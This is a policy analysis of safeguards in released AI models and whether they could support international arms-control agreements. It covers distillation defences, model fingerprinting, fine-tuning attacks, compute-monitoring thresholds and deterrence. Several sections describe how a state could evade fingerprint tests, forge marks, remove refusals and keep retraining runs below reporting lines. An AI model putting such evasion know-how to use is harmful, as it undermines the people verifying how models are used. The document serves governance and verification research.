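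*Altered outputs.* The three US agencies advise companies to change their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less. This also harms honest users who are wrongly suspected. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised in June for hidden changes of this kind in Claude Fable 5, after researchers objected that they could distort evaluations. Anthropic said it would instead openly pass suspect requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the launch announcement had already promised this for distillation, so it is unclear which answers Anthropic had secretly altered.

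Under the open version, the student learns from Opus 4.8, so the copier loses only the difference between the two models. The secret version might do more damage, but public measurements of how much it weakens a student seem to be lacking. The agencies say the Chinese companies already use quality checks to spot such countermeasures.

### What is left on the copier's own machines

Most of these defences weaken or disappear when the model runs in a government laboratory, where no company sees the requests.

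| Defence | Online service | Locked hardware | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting use or closing accounts | Yes | Only a limit built into the lock | No |
| Detecting unusual use | Yes | Only if the lock reports on its user | No |
| Withholding probabilities and reasoning | Yes | Yes, if only the final text leaves the protected area | No |
| Altering outputs | Yes, and the company can keep changing its method | Only by a method fixed in advance or delivered in updates | Only by training it into the model, for every user |

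Once a model's weights are released, the developer's only remaining defense against distillation is to design the model so that its ordinary answers are bad training data for a copy. The developer would have to degrade those answers for clinics and schools too. A copier could compare them with another model's answers and would have unlimited time to find the pattern in the degradation.

A hardware lock keeps more of the defences, if its designers include them. The sealed processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could in principle enforce a daily limit on output. At 10 million tokens a day, or 5,000 answers of 2,000 tokens, one machine would need almost nine years to write 32 billion tokens, but a government with a hundred machines would need about a month. A limit ten times lower would raise that to ten months, and would leave a hospital with 500 answers a day per machine. Any limit loose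 enough for ordinary customers would also let a laboratory collect a set the size of the Shanghai one, which one machine could write in a day at the higher limit or in ten days at the lower.

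## Fingerprints that trace a converted model to its source

Even if a government gets past every safeguard, its converted model still resembles the original. A fingerprint is a feature that lets others recognise the resemblance. Some developers plant fingerprints before release, usually by training the model to give set answers to secret prompts. Other fingerprints occur naturally, because fine-tuning leaves most of a model's weights and behaviour close to the original's.

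Companies mainly want fingerprints to catch people who break a licence. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a Stanford team withdrew its model Llama3-V in 2024 after outsiders put questions to it and found that it derived from a Chinese model. Parties to an agreement could use the same tests to link a weapons laboratory's assistant to the released model it was built from.

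### Planting secret prompts

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, describe a leading way to plant marks, which they call Perinucleus sampling:

1. *Write the prompts.* The developer picks a common English word and has a language model write the start of an ordinary sentence with it, about 16 tokens long. One example is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role".
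2. *Choose the answers.* For each prompt, the developer ranks the possible next tokens by the model's own probabilities. The developer skips the likeliest ones, which together make up 80%, and picks one at random from the next three. The protein sentence continues with "as", where most writers would put "in".
3. *Teach the pairs.* The developer fine-tunes the model on the prompts and answers. To protect its general ability, the developer mixes in ordinary text and pulls the weights part of the way back to their original values after each step.
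4. *Test a suspect.* An inspector sends the prompts to the suspect model and counts the agreed answers.

The inspector needs the secret list and a way to question the suspect model, but not its weights. Answers picked at random from the whole vocabulary would be more distinctive, but teaching a model more than about 256 of them damaged it. With Perinucleus answers, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of ability.

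### The chance of a coincidence

Suppose an inspector sends 20 secret prompts and gets 8 of the agreed answers, and that an unrelated model would give each agreed answer by accident one time in a thousand. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least $m$ matches in $n$ prompts is

$$P=\sum_{i=m}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

where $p$ is the chance of an accidental match on one prompt. With $n=20$, $m=8$ and $p=0.001$, almost all of the sum comes from its first term:

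$$125{,}970\times(0.001)^{8}\times(0.999)^{12}\approx1.2\times10^{-19}$$

There are 125,970 ways to choose which 8 of the 20 prompts match. The probability of a false match with one model's secret list is about 1 in $10^{19}$. If an inspector compared the suspect with the secret lists of 1,000 released models, the probability of a false match would still be only about 1 in $10^{16}$.

The result depends heavily on $p$. Nasery and colleagues found that the unmarked version of their model gave the planted answers an average probability of 1.4%, well above one in a thousand.

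| Chance of an accidental match on each prompt | Where the figure comes from | Chance of 8 or more matches in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | The example above | 1 in 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1% | Answer drawn at random from 100 candidates | 1 in 88 billion |
| 1.4% | Average for the unmarked model | 1 in 6 billion |
| 33% | Answer drawn at random from 3 candidates | 1 in 3 |

The second and fourth rows are upper limits that hold for any model whose makers don't know the secret. Whatever an unrelated model answers, it will match a random draw from $k$ candidates at most one time in $k$ on average. The true rate is usually much lower, but a government accused on this evidence could insist on using the limit. Drawing from more candidates lowers the limit, but the model's ability declines beyond about 100 candidates.

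Testing more prompts also helps. With $M$ prompts, Nasery and colleagues prove that the chance of a false match is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{2}{M}\big(m-\tfrac{M}{k}\big)^2\Big)$$

Of the 1,024 pairs planted with $k=3$, 77% (about 788) remained after fine-tuning. By the formula, the chance of that many accidental matches is below 1 in $10^{169}$.

All of these figures assume that an unrelated model's matches on different prompts are independent. If the developer draws each answer separately and keeps the draws secret, the matches are independent however the model behaves. Independence fails if the list leaks. Suppose one unrelated model in a thousand had picked up the leaked list in its training data. That model would match all 20 prompts, so the chance of a coincidental match would be at least 1 in 1,000, however many prompts the inspector sent.

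### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a natural fingerprint that needs no preparation by the developer. The fingerprint is the order of the thousands of small calculating units in each layer of a language model. Before pretraining, the developer fills the units' weights with random numbers, so their order is arbitrary and shuffling them would produce an equally good model. But once the order exists, ordinary fine-tuning preserves it.

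To test two models of the same design, Zhu and colleagues take the following steps:

1. They take the weights of every unit in a given layer of both models.
2. They pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall.
3. They check whether the pairs are in the same order. If one model derives from the other, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models started from separate random numbers, every order is equally likely. With only ten units, the right order would come up by chance once in 3.6 million tries.
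4. They combine the results from all the layers into one probability.

For the third step they use the rank correlation

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}\big(\pi(i)-i\big)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

where $h$ is the number of units and $\pi(i)$ is the partner of unit $i$. It equals 1 when every unit pairs with its counterpart and averages zero for a random order.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 published models of the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, over a third of the amount originally used to train Llama 2. Few conversions would involve that much text. The probability of a match this close between Llemma and Llama 2 arising by chance was at most about $2\times10^{-308}$, the smallest number the software could represent.

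They also looked for false positives by training two models on the same data from different random starting weights. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training, and only one of the 16 p-values was below 5%, about what chance would produce.

This method requires the weights of both models. The source model's weights are public, so any government with a copy of the suspect model's weights could repeat the test without trusting the developer or the accuser. This isn't possible with secret prompts, because only people who know the prompts can run the test, and the prompts can't be reused once others have seen them.

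### Comparing answers

Inspectors can also look for natural similarity in what the models write. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, from 2025, describes a test that sends the same prompts to the suspect, the supposed source and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the source's answers agree with those of each other model. The suspect counts as a derivative only if it agrees with the source significantly more often than the most similar control does. The result depends on the choice of controls, because two independent models trained on much the same text might agree with each other more often than either does with a poorly chosen control.

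Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, use only text that a model has already produced. They report that the text's origin remains detectable in distilled models, and even among light adaptations of the same original model. They also tested paraphrasing the text, removing its obvious cues and changing its language.

### Survival after fine-tuning, merging and compression

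Fine-tuning gradually erases planted marks. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned marked versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a general set of instructions and answers. In the version with 1,024 planted pairs, 77% survived, and in the version with 8,192, over 60% did. More fine-tuning text erased more pairs. Mathematics problems erased fewer than the general instructions did, probably because they had less in common with the everyday sentences in the planted prompts. If so, a weapons laboratory that fine-tunes on test reports might leave most marks intact.

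Other planted marks have held up in similar tests. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) covers 51 fine-tuned models and reports that the best variant of its mark persisted through extensive fine-tuning. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their marks after fine-tuning on two outside datasets. It also reports that the marks survived quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely.

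Merging, or averaging the weights of two models, removes more of the marks. When Nasery and colleagues averaged a marked model equally with an unmarked relative, 61% of the marks survived. When the marked model made up only a fifth of the average, about 10% survived.

The standing instructions that many tools put in front of every question can also hide marks. A general staff's planning tool would probably have them too. In one test, Nasery and colleagues could detect 99% of the marks without such instructions but only 55% with them. Planting the marks with varied instructions in front restored detection to 98%.

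How well natural fingerprints last depends on what the test compares. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that one method that compares weights directly found almost no similarity after pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it. The paper's own measure, TrFP, stayed close to its maximum for every fine-tuned model. Zhu and colleagues worked out which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build two smaller models.

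*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse requests as its fingerprint. The fingerprint identified 76 derivatives with high accuracy and survived fine-tuning, merging and compression, but it is vulnerable to attacks that remove the refusals. Someone adapting a model for weapons work has good reason to remove them, so the fingerprint is least reliable in the case that matters most for an agreement.

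### Distillation

Distillation is harder to trace, because the student learns only from the teacher's answers. The student learns the responses to secret prompts only if the copier happens to ask those prompts, which is unlikely because the copier doesn't know them. Statistical marks, which slightly favour certain words throughout a model's answers, can pass to a student, according to earlier research that Nasery and colleagues cite.

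Zhu and colleagues deliberately treat a distilled student with its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher. If the copier started from another open-weight model instead, as most governments would, the weight test would match the student to that model, and the inspector would learn nothing about the teacher, which may have supplied the abilities that mattered. Traces in the student's writing might still point to the teacher, but nobody has shown that they would be strong enough evidence for one government to accuse another.

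### Results against a party that hides the source

Most of these survival tests involve people who aren't trying to remove the mark. *Stemma* (2026), which tests a suspect model using only its written answers to questions, explicitly assumes that nobody has adapted the model to evade the test. A government that has broken an agreement would have a strong motive to adapt it.

Seven months after the Perinucleus paper, Nasery and Contente's team tested ten planted and natural fingerprinting schemes, including Perinucleus, against a host who has the weights and knows how the scheme works but not the secret prompts. The host wants to answer ordinary users well while failing the inspector's test. The host could evade the test completely in eight of the ten schemes and on 94% of prompts in a ninth, usually reducing the model's general ability by less than 10%. The models had about 1 to 8 billion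 weights, and the host did not have to retrain them.

The tenth scheme used a statistical mark in answers on one subject, such as health. The host suppressed it on 65% of prompts, and the model kept 92% of its ability, but the remaining prompts may still be enough for an inspector to identify the model. The test counted a prompt as marked if its pattern would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If 35% of prompts still passed, an inspector with 20 prompts would expect seven positives, and the probability of getting seven or more by chance would be about 1 in 1.4 billion. This again assumes independence, which is doubtful because answers with this kind of mark share word patterns. Nasery and colleagues consider the scheme more secure than those that rely on memorised answers.

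They did not study inspectors who have the weights, but Zhu and colleagues did. Zhu and colleagues concede that anyone could defeat their basic test by reordering the model's units, which leaves its answers unchanged. So they designed a second test that doesn't rely on the original order. It compares two sets of weights that, they conjecture, nobody can reorder separately without changing the answers. This test does not give an exact probability, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models its results were spread about as evenly as exact probabilities would be.

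To imitate an evader, Zhu and colleagues took a derivative of Llama 2 and retrained one part of each of its 32 layers from scratch, one layer at a time. The test still linked the model to Llama 2 every time. They call this opponent only "somewhat strong", and a state could alter all the layers together. No published result shows how well the test would work against that.

### Forged marks and false accusations

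An accuser could cheat by recording the oddest answers from a rival's model and later claiming they were secret fingerprints. Chain and Hash, a scheme by Russinovich and Salem, guards against this by calculating the answers from the prompts and a secret key, so that nobody can pick them to suit a particular model. Nasery and colleagues say the same technique would work with Perinucleus prompts. Developers could also deposit a sealed, dated list of their prompts and answers with an international body before releasing a model.

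These precautions do not stop someone who knows the pairs from copying a genuine mark into an unrelated model by fine-tuning. The developer knows the pairs from the start, and its government could demand them. Everyone who watches a test also learns its prompts, so Nasery and colleagues recommend assuming that each prompt is public after one use. At 20 prompts a test, 24,576 pairs would be enough for about 1,200 tests if they all survived.

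A government could frame another state without forging a fingerprint. It could download a model published by a company in that state, fine-tune it on military documents and leave the result where investigators will find it. Fingerprint tests would correctly identify the source model, but anyone who took the developer's nationality as evidence of who converted it would accuse the wrong government.

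Separate marks for each recipient would help show whose copy was converted. If a developer supplies its model only to named customers, it can give each copy its own set of secret prompts. Recipients might compare their copies to find the marks, so Nasery and colleagues assign each mark to a random selection of copies. In their simulations with 2,048 copies, three recipients working together were almost always caught once there were more than 2,048 marks in total, about 500 in each copy. This could suit hardware-locked models that a developer supplies to particular governments, but it can't work for a public download, where everyone gets the same file. Separate marks also make forgery more tempting, because the developer would know every recipient's marks and could plant one government's marks in a model it wanted to blame on that government.

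### Evidence from a military system

Inspectors would rarely have the access that these tests require. A weapons laboratory doesn't offer its converted model to the public, so outsiders can't query it. Evidence would have to come from captured equipment, a leak or an agreed inspection.

| What investigators have | Test they could use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, from a leak or a captured computer | Comparison of weights | Finds no link between a distilled student and its teacher |
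| A chance to question the model during an inspection | Secret prompts, or agreement with the source's answers | The owner can suppress marks or connect a different model |
| Documents that the model wrote | Traces in the text | People may have edited the text, and many methods can only choose from a fixed list of models |

A leaked or captured copy of the converted model is the strongest evidence, provided that its owner hasn't encrypted the weights. Investigators would also need to show that their copy of the source model is genuine. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures for this, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A signature confirms that a file is exactly the one the developer published, so it would authenticate the source but not the converted model, which no longer matches the published file.

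Secret prompts are useful only if the developer planted some. Casper and colleagues examined the 2025 technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models and found no mention of any method for tracing derivatives. They caution that a safeguard missing from a report may still exist, and a developer who had planted secret prompts might choose not to disclose them. The developer's own government could avoid the prompts by using a copy of the model from before they were planted. A weight test would still show that this copy and the released model were related, since planting the prompts changes the weights only a little.

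Even a perfect match only identifies a source model or a close relative of it. Two models can match because both derive from a third. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Zhu and colleagues' test links it to Meta's Llama 2, but it came from Mistral, which confirmed after the leak that it had shared the model privately with early customers. No one could have determined from the weights who made the model or who leaked it.

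For a military derivative, that information would have to come from evidence such as where investigators found the computer, who had been using it and what other files it held. This evidence is hard to get, which limits how far the risk of being identified could deter a government.

A match is also little evidence of when the conversion took place. If the developer trained the source model after the agreement took effect, the conversion must also have happened after that date. But if the model is older than the agreement, the accused government can say that it did the conversion while it was still legal, and the fingerprint can't prove otherwise.

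## What higher conversion costs buy: delay, detectability and deterrence

A fingerprint helps only after someone has found a converted model. Safeguards should act earlier by making conversion expensive, which could delay it, make it easier to detect, or deter a government from trying. How much this achieves depends on what else the converter could do with the same money and time.

### The cheapest route

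Someone who wants a capable model without its safeguard has four options: break the safeguard, distil the model, take a substitute model, or train a new one. Whichever they choose, they still have to fine-tune the result for military work, which costs about the same each time. The barrier that a safeguard puts up is therefore

$$C=\min\big(C_{\mathrm{break}},\;C_{\mathrm{distil}},\;C_{\mathrm{substitute}},\;C_{\mathrm{train}}\big)$$

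Each term is the cost of one route for a particular converter, and it is infinite if that converter can't use the route. Making a safeguard harder to break raises only the first term. Once that term exceeds the lowest of the others, raising it further doesn't increase the converter's minimum cost.

Henderson and colleagues set a goal for their self-destructing models that compares just two of these terms, the costs of breaking and of training. In the same paper, however, they point out that restricting access to a model works only if every developer of a comparable model agrees to do the same, because otherwise malicious actors "can simply turn to this alternative". Safeguards inside the weights also work only if every such developer agrees to use them.

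A hardware-locked model is a useful example because a general staff that wants a planning tool could use any of the four routes. The table reuses rough prices from earlier sections for 300 attempts to break a lock, for generating 32 billion distilled tokens (excluding the cost of training the student model) and for pretraining GPT-4.

| Route | Small group with $1 million | State without its own frontier model | State with its own frontier model |
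|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the lock | $9 million, out of reach | $9 million | $9 million, or nothing if its own company kept the original |
| Distilling | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Taking a substitute | Free | Free | Free |
| Training a new model | $78 million, out of reach | $78 million, and engineers it may not have | Already paid for |

The cheapest route is free in all three columns because the leading open-weight models come without locks. If every publisher adopted locks, the small group and the state without its own frontier model would have to distil, using an older unlocked model as the student. This would cost them $160,000 plus the cost of training the student. The state with its own frontier model would use that model. Nobody would pay the $9 million to get past the lock, so doubling the lock's strength would gain a developer nothing.

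The result is different for a weapons laboratory that faces a model trained on filtered data. Distilling doesn't help because the teacher never learned the subject, so breaking the safeguard means teaching the model from suitable texts. Judging by the cost of the WMDP material, a small group might have to spend over $200,000 to assemble these texts, while the laboratory already has an archive. At the price assumed earlier of $6,250 for a run on a trillion-weight model, 20 runs would cost each of them $125,000. Filtering therefore costs the group more than the laboratory, unless both can download an unfiltered model of similar quality.

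### How long the delay lasts

The same reasoning applies to time. If $T_{\mathrm{break}}$ is the time a converter needs to break the safeguard and $T_{\mathrm{substitute}}$ is the time until a comparable model without it appears, both counted from the release, the safeguard buys a delay of

$$D=\min\big(T_{\mathrm{break}},\;T_{\mathrm{substitute}}\big)$$

If a safeguard takes six months to break and a substitute appears after four, the delay is four months. It would still be four months if the safeguard took two years to break. Distillation can shorten the delay further, because writing the training text would take only about a month in the earlier example of a locked model.

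Safeguards in some models cause no delay, even at release. Mistral's Large 4 has been available for download since 29 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company's own documentation ranks open-weight models from China above it on a widely used index of general ability. A government that wants general ability and is willing to use a Chinese model would not be delayed by any safeguard in Large 4.

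Which models count as substitutes depends on the task. Gerke reports in *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor* that Large 4 solved 18 of 19 problems in a timed hacking exercise, while GLM-5.2 came second with 16. If these figures, which come from Mistral, are right, someone converting a model for hacking had a reason to prefer Large 4, and a safeguard on it could have left them with extra work or a weaker model.

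The delay also depends on how many publishers adopt the safeguard. Suppose that four publishers each release a comparable model without it about once a year, at unrelated times. The average wait for the next such model is three months. If three of the four adopt the safeguard, the wait rises to a year. If all four do, the delay depends on how long the safeguard takes to break. Persuading more publishers to adopt the safeguard can therefore add more delay than improving it.

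Uncertainty about when a substitute will appear shortens the expected delay. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to break and a substitute is equally likely to appear after one month or seven. The average wait for a substitute is four months, but the delay from the safeguard is either one month or six, an average of 3.5. The time needed to break a safeguard may also fall from one release to the next, as RAND's point about reusing capabilities implies.

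If a safeguard delayed a state by four months on every release, the state would always be working with a weaker model, behind by about the gap that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models this spring. That would make little difference to a decade-long weapons programme. It could matter more in hacking, where defenders might use the new model during those months to find and repair software flaws before attackers could use it without restrictions.

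### Whether monitoring would notice the retraining

Retraining takes computation, and inspectors can monitor the chips that do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for MIRI that includes such monitoring. It concerns AI far more capable than humans, not weapons conversion, but its definition of training includes fine-tuning. A party would have to report any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations) before it began, and inspectors would have to approve it. Smaller runs would need no approval. The treaty would also ban using more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train an existing model further.

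A common rule estimates the computation in a training run as

$$F\approx 6\,N\,T$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $T$ is the number of tokens it trains on. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out the corrections takes about four more. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, an online guide, derives the rule by leaving out the cost of attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. The rule therefore suits training on shorter texts.

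The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues made on their filtered models used 305 million tokens, and each model had 6.9 billion weights:

$$6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(3.05\times10^{8})\approx1.26\times10^{19}$$

This is about 800 times below the monitoring line. A cruder check counts every operation the hardware could have done. The attack ran for 17 hours on two chips, which could have done at most $1.2\times10^{20}$ operations at the nominal speed of Nvidia's H100 (about 990 trillion operations a second each). That is still more than 80 times below the line.

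Larger models need more computation per token, though less than their size suggests. Many of them have a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the weights work on each token. For such models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the experts in use. Gerke reports that about 49 billion of Large 4's trillion weights are active. The number of tokens needed to reach the line is then

$$T=\frac{10^{22}}{6\times(4.9\times10^{10})}\approx3.4\times10^{10}$$

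or 34 billion tokens. The model's documentation puts the active weights at about 52 billion, according to news.at, which would lower this to 32 billion. The table compares some runs with the line. Unless it says otherwise, each model trains once on the text.

| Run | Tokens | Active weights | FLOP | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Shanghai researchers' distilled examples on Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5 million | 72 billion | $9.3\times10^{18}$ | 1,100 times below |
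| Longest attack on the filtered models | 305 million | 6.9 billion | $1.3\times10^{19}$ | 800 times below |
| The same text on Large 4 | 305 million | 49 billion | $9.0\times10^{19}$ | 110 times below |
| Five passes through a billion-token archive on Large 4 | 5 billion | 49 billion | $1.5\times10^{21}$ | 7 times below |
| A student the size of Large 4 on 16 million distilled answers | 32 billion | 49 billion | $9.4\times10^{21}$ | Just below |
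| Training a model like the near-frontier ones of 2025 | n/a | n/a | $3$ to $5\times10^{24}$ | 300 to 500 times above |

A laboratory could train Large 4 on an archive of a billion tokens, equal to 100,000 reports of 10,000 tokens each, 33 times before reaching the reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP. Training by trial and error would bring it closer to the threshold, because the model also has to generate its own practice text. At two operations per weight to write each token and six to learn from it, Large 4 would reach the threshold after about 25 billion tokens, or two and a half million practice war games of 10,000 tokens each. A general staff that ran two million such games would not have to report the training.

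Of the four routes, only training a new model is sure to cross the line by a wide margin. A safeguard would therefore make conversion more visible only if it made the other three routes costlier than training a new model, or if breaking it took vastly more computation. The attack on the filtered models would have to take 800 times more. The increases measured for SpecDef (about tenfold) and DETER (over twentyfold, compared with filtering alone) are far smaller. Even if a twentyfold increase held for a model the size of Large 4, the attack in the table's third row would be less than a fifth of the way to the line.

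Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. To catch the attack on the filtered models, an agreement would have to monitor runs of around $10^{19}$ FLOP. A company that fine-tuned Large 4 once on 50 million tokens of its own manuals would use $1.5\times10^{19}$ FLOP. Inspectors would then have to examine the work of clinics, banks and universities to find one weapons laboratory, because they could not identify it from the amount of computation. As a precedent for leaving out what nobody can check, Scher and colleagues mention that the 1963 test ban did not cover underground nuclear tests, because they were difficult to detect.

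The monitoring line would also become less useful each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, training with $10^{22}$ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with $8\times10^{23}$ FLOP now.

The draft's rules on hardware would not catch small runs either. They allow clusters of up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to stay outside declared facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in 7.3 days. They think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The attack on the filtered models needed two chips. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the many powerful models that are already public, so they aim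 only to prevent large modifications. Their limits do serve that purpose, but a conversion to weapons use can be a small modification.

### What a missing safeguard proves

Even if inspectors found a converted model, its owner could say that the changes were innocent. A safeguard might make that harder to believe, because removing one can be a deliberate act. How much a missing safeguard proves depends on how often safeguards also disappear during honest work. If $W$ stands for a weapons conversion, $H$ for honest adaptation and $M$ for a missing safeguard, then

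$$\frac{P(W\mid M)}{P(H\mid M)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(M\mid W)}{P(M\mid H)}$$

Suppose investigators start with a 20% suspicion that a model was converted to weapons use, or odds of one to four, and that 90% of weapons conversions lack the safeguard. If 30% of honest adaptations lack it too, finding it missing multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the suspicion to 43%. If only 1% of honest adaptations lack it, the same finding multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the suspicion to 96%.

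Most current safeguards can be weakened unintentionally, because harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals and bring back suppressed knowledge. A user can also download a model whose refusals someone else has already removed. The absence of these safeguards in a military model would therefore prove little about its owner's intentions.

Breaking a hardware lock is much better evidence of intent, because adapting a chatbot for customer service does not require opening a sealed chip and extracting its keys. Removing SpecDef falls in between. It requires deliberately rewriting the weights, but SpecDef blocks every kind of fine-tuning, so a clinic would also have an innocent reason to remove it. Data filtering leaves no safeguard to remove, so the evidence of intent would be the material used to retrain the model, which the laboratory would keep secret.

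Of the two conversions described at the start, the weapons assistant is more likely to leave this kind of evidence than the planning tool. A general staff can adapt a model to plan troop movements without removing any safeguard, unless the model has a hardware lock. A government also leaves no broken safeguard behind if it uses a substitute model or gets the unprotected original from its own company.

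An agreement could instead presume intent from an observable fact. Scher and colleagues do this in their draft, where unauthorised development beyond the limits on training "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence, so investigators would not have to prove what the government was thinking. But that presumption applies only above a computation limit, and the conversions in the table could stay below it. A presumption based on removing a safeguard would have to exempt the many people who lose or remove one for ordinary reasons.

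### When the threat of discovery deters

A government that weighs costs and benefits will leave a model alone if

$$C+p\,S\;\ge\;G$$

To deter a government from converting a released model to weapons use, the probability $p$ that others catch it and act must be at least $(G-C)/S$. Here $G$ is what the converted model is worth to the government, $C$ is the cost of the cheapest conversion route, and $S$ is the loss the government would suffer if others caught it and acted.

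Suppose the conversion is worth $500 million to a state, and that sanctions and other reactions would cost it $5 billion. If conversion is free, $p$ has to reach 10% to deter the state. If the cheapest route is to spend $9 million breaking a lock, $p$ has to reach 9.8%. A safeguard that the state can easily afford to break does almost nothing to deter it.

The safeguard could help more by providing evidence. Write $p=d\,q$, where $d$ is the chance that others discover the conversion and $q$ is the chance that they then accept it as deliberate and respond. Assume that a broken lock raises $q$ from 50% to 90%:

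| Chance of discovery | $p$ without the evidence | $p$ with the evidence | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5% | 13.5% | Only with the evidence |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | No |

In the second row, even perfect proof would not deter the state, because $p$ can't exceed the chance of discovery. The penalty would have to be about $27 billion to deter the state at 1.8%. That is over five times the assumed figure, and other governments might not be willing to impose it.

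The second row is probably closer to reality. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) says that states can't reliably get detailed knowledge of one another's computing. It rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. It expects that a few years of intense work could make rules on computing in data centres verifiable. That improvement would come from new verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked, not from safeguards in released models. Verification would also have to cover a machine with a handful of chips in a weapons laboratory.

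A long effort to break a safeguard is more likely to be discovered than a short one. If each month of secret work carried a 2% risk of exposure, six months would carry about 11%. A government that waited four months for a substitute would run none of that risk while it waited.

A government's motives are also hard to measure in money. A government that believes its survival is at stake may put an enormous value on $G$, and one that cares about its reputation may put an enormous value on $S$. These differences could easily outweigh the few million dollars that a safeguard adds to $C$.

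### Small groups, states and the danger of false confidence

Small groups may never have to weigh the penalty, because they can't afford the conversion. Teaching a filtered model from bought material came to about $325,000 in the example above, which is far beyond an individual hacker's budget and about a third of the budget RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate. A state with an archive would pay only for the runs, which would take just over 1% of an OC4 operation's budget. However, a small group's conversion cost falls to zero once anyone publishes a retrained copy. Most safeguards therefore help mainly by stopping or slowing people who are not parties to any agreement. Governments may well value that, but it does not show that another government is keeping its promises.

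Henderson and colleagues, who favour modest barriers, argue that every existing measure against misuse has gaps. Export controls on chips, for example, can hinder pretraining but do little to stop people from adapting a model they have already downloaded. Each measure still makes misuse harder, and a barrier inside the weights keeps working after the others have failed. Henderson and colleagues also argue that if people regularly adapted open models for harmful purposes, regulators might restrict release altogether, which would hurt researchers and small firms.

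O'Brien and colleagues likewise present filtering as one layer among several, an idea they take from safety engineering. If one barrier stops 90% of attackers and a second independently stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. Independence is a reasonable assumption for novices, who fail for many different reasons, but a doubtful one for a state, because a team that can defeat one barrier can probably defeat the other. Extra layers also raise only $C_{\mathrm{break}}$, so a converter with a cheaper route can ignore them.

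The opposing worry is that governments will trust a barrier more than they should. Researchers can measure only the attacks they try, so the cheapest attack that works in a test sets a ceiling on the true cost of breaking a safeguard:

$$C_{\mathrm{break}}\;\le\;C_{\mathrm{cheapest\ tested}}$$

Better research can only lower this upper bound. Rosati and colleagues lowered it for the filtered models, so the original delay was not a minimum.

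False confidence in safeguards can also affect a developer's decision to release a model. According to news.at, Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adapted the model's safeguards accordingly. Outsiders cannot tell how much the model's 96.6% refusal rate influenced the release, but a developer who relied on such a figure would be depending on a safeguard that fine-tuning usually removes.

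Both views can be right, depending on what governments do once the barrier exists. If governments keep the inspections and export controls they would have had anyway, the only drawback of a weak safeguard is what legitimate users lose, which is a lot with TAR and almost nothing with filtering. If governments cut back on inspections because of the safeguard, they may end up worse off than with no safeguard. For example, inspectors who visited once a year because a test had suggested a twelve-month delay would miss a conversion that took three weeks.

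## The legal standard a safeguard would have to meet

A safeguard has legal weight when somebody's rights or duties under an agreement depend on whether it works. It can have this weight in three roles, and the parties would lose something different in each if it failed.

An agreement could forbid developers from releasing a capable model unless it has a safeguard that passes a specified test, and each government would enforce the rule on its own companies. If someone later defeats the safeguard, the other parties would still have the inspections and export controls they had before.

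Other states might rely on the safeguard in place of another control. They might stop inspecting a country's weapons laboratories, or lift limits on its chips, because they believe it can't convert the models it can download. If they are wrong, they have also given up their best means of finding out.

Investigators who find a converted model in a military system could argue that its owner must have removed the safeguard deliberately. By then the safeguard has failed as a barrier, and its value depends on how strongly its absence proves intent.

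Nuclear arms control has long dealt with the related problem of deciding when a weapon or its ingredients would be hard enough to bring back into use that other states can stop checking.

### When nuclear inspections end

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the word "safeguards" for accounting and inspection, not for barriers. Its standard text for agreements with states allows safeguards on nuclear material to end on any of three grounds, which Fattah and Khlebnikov quote in *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*. The Agency must determine that the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or has become "practicably irrecoverable".

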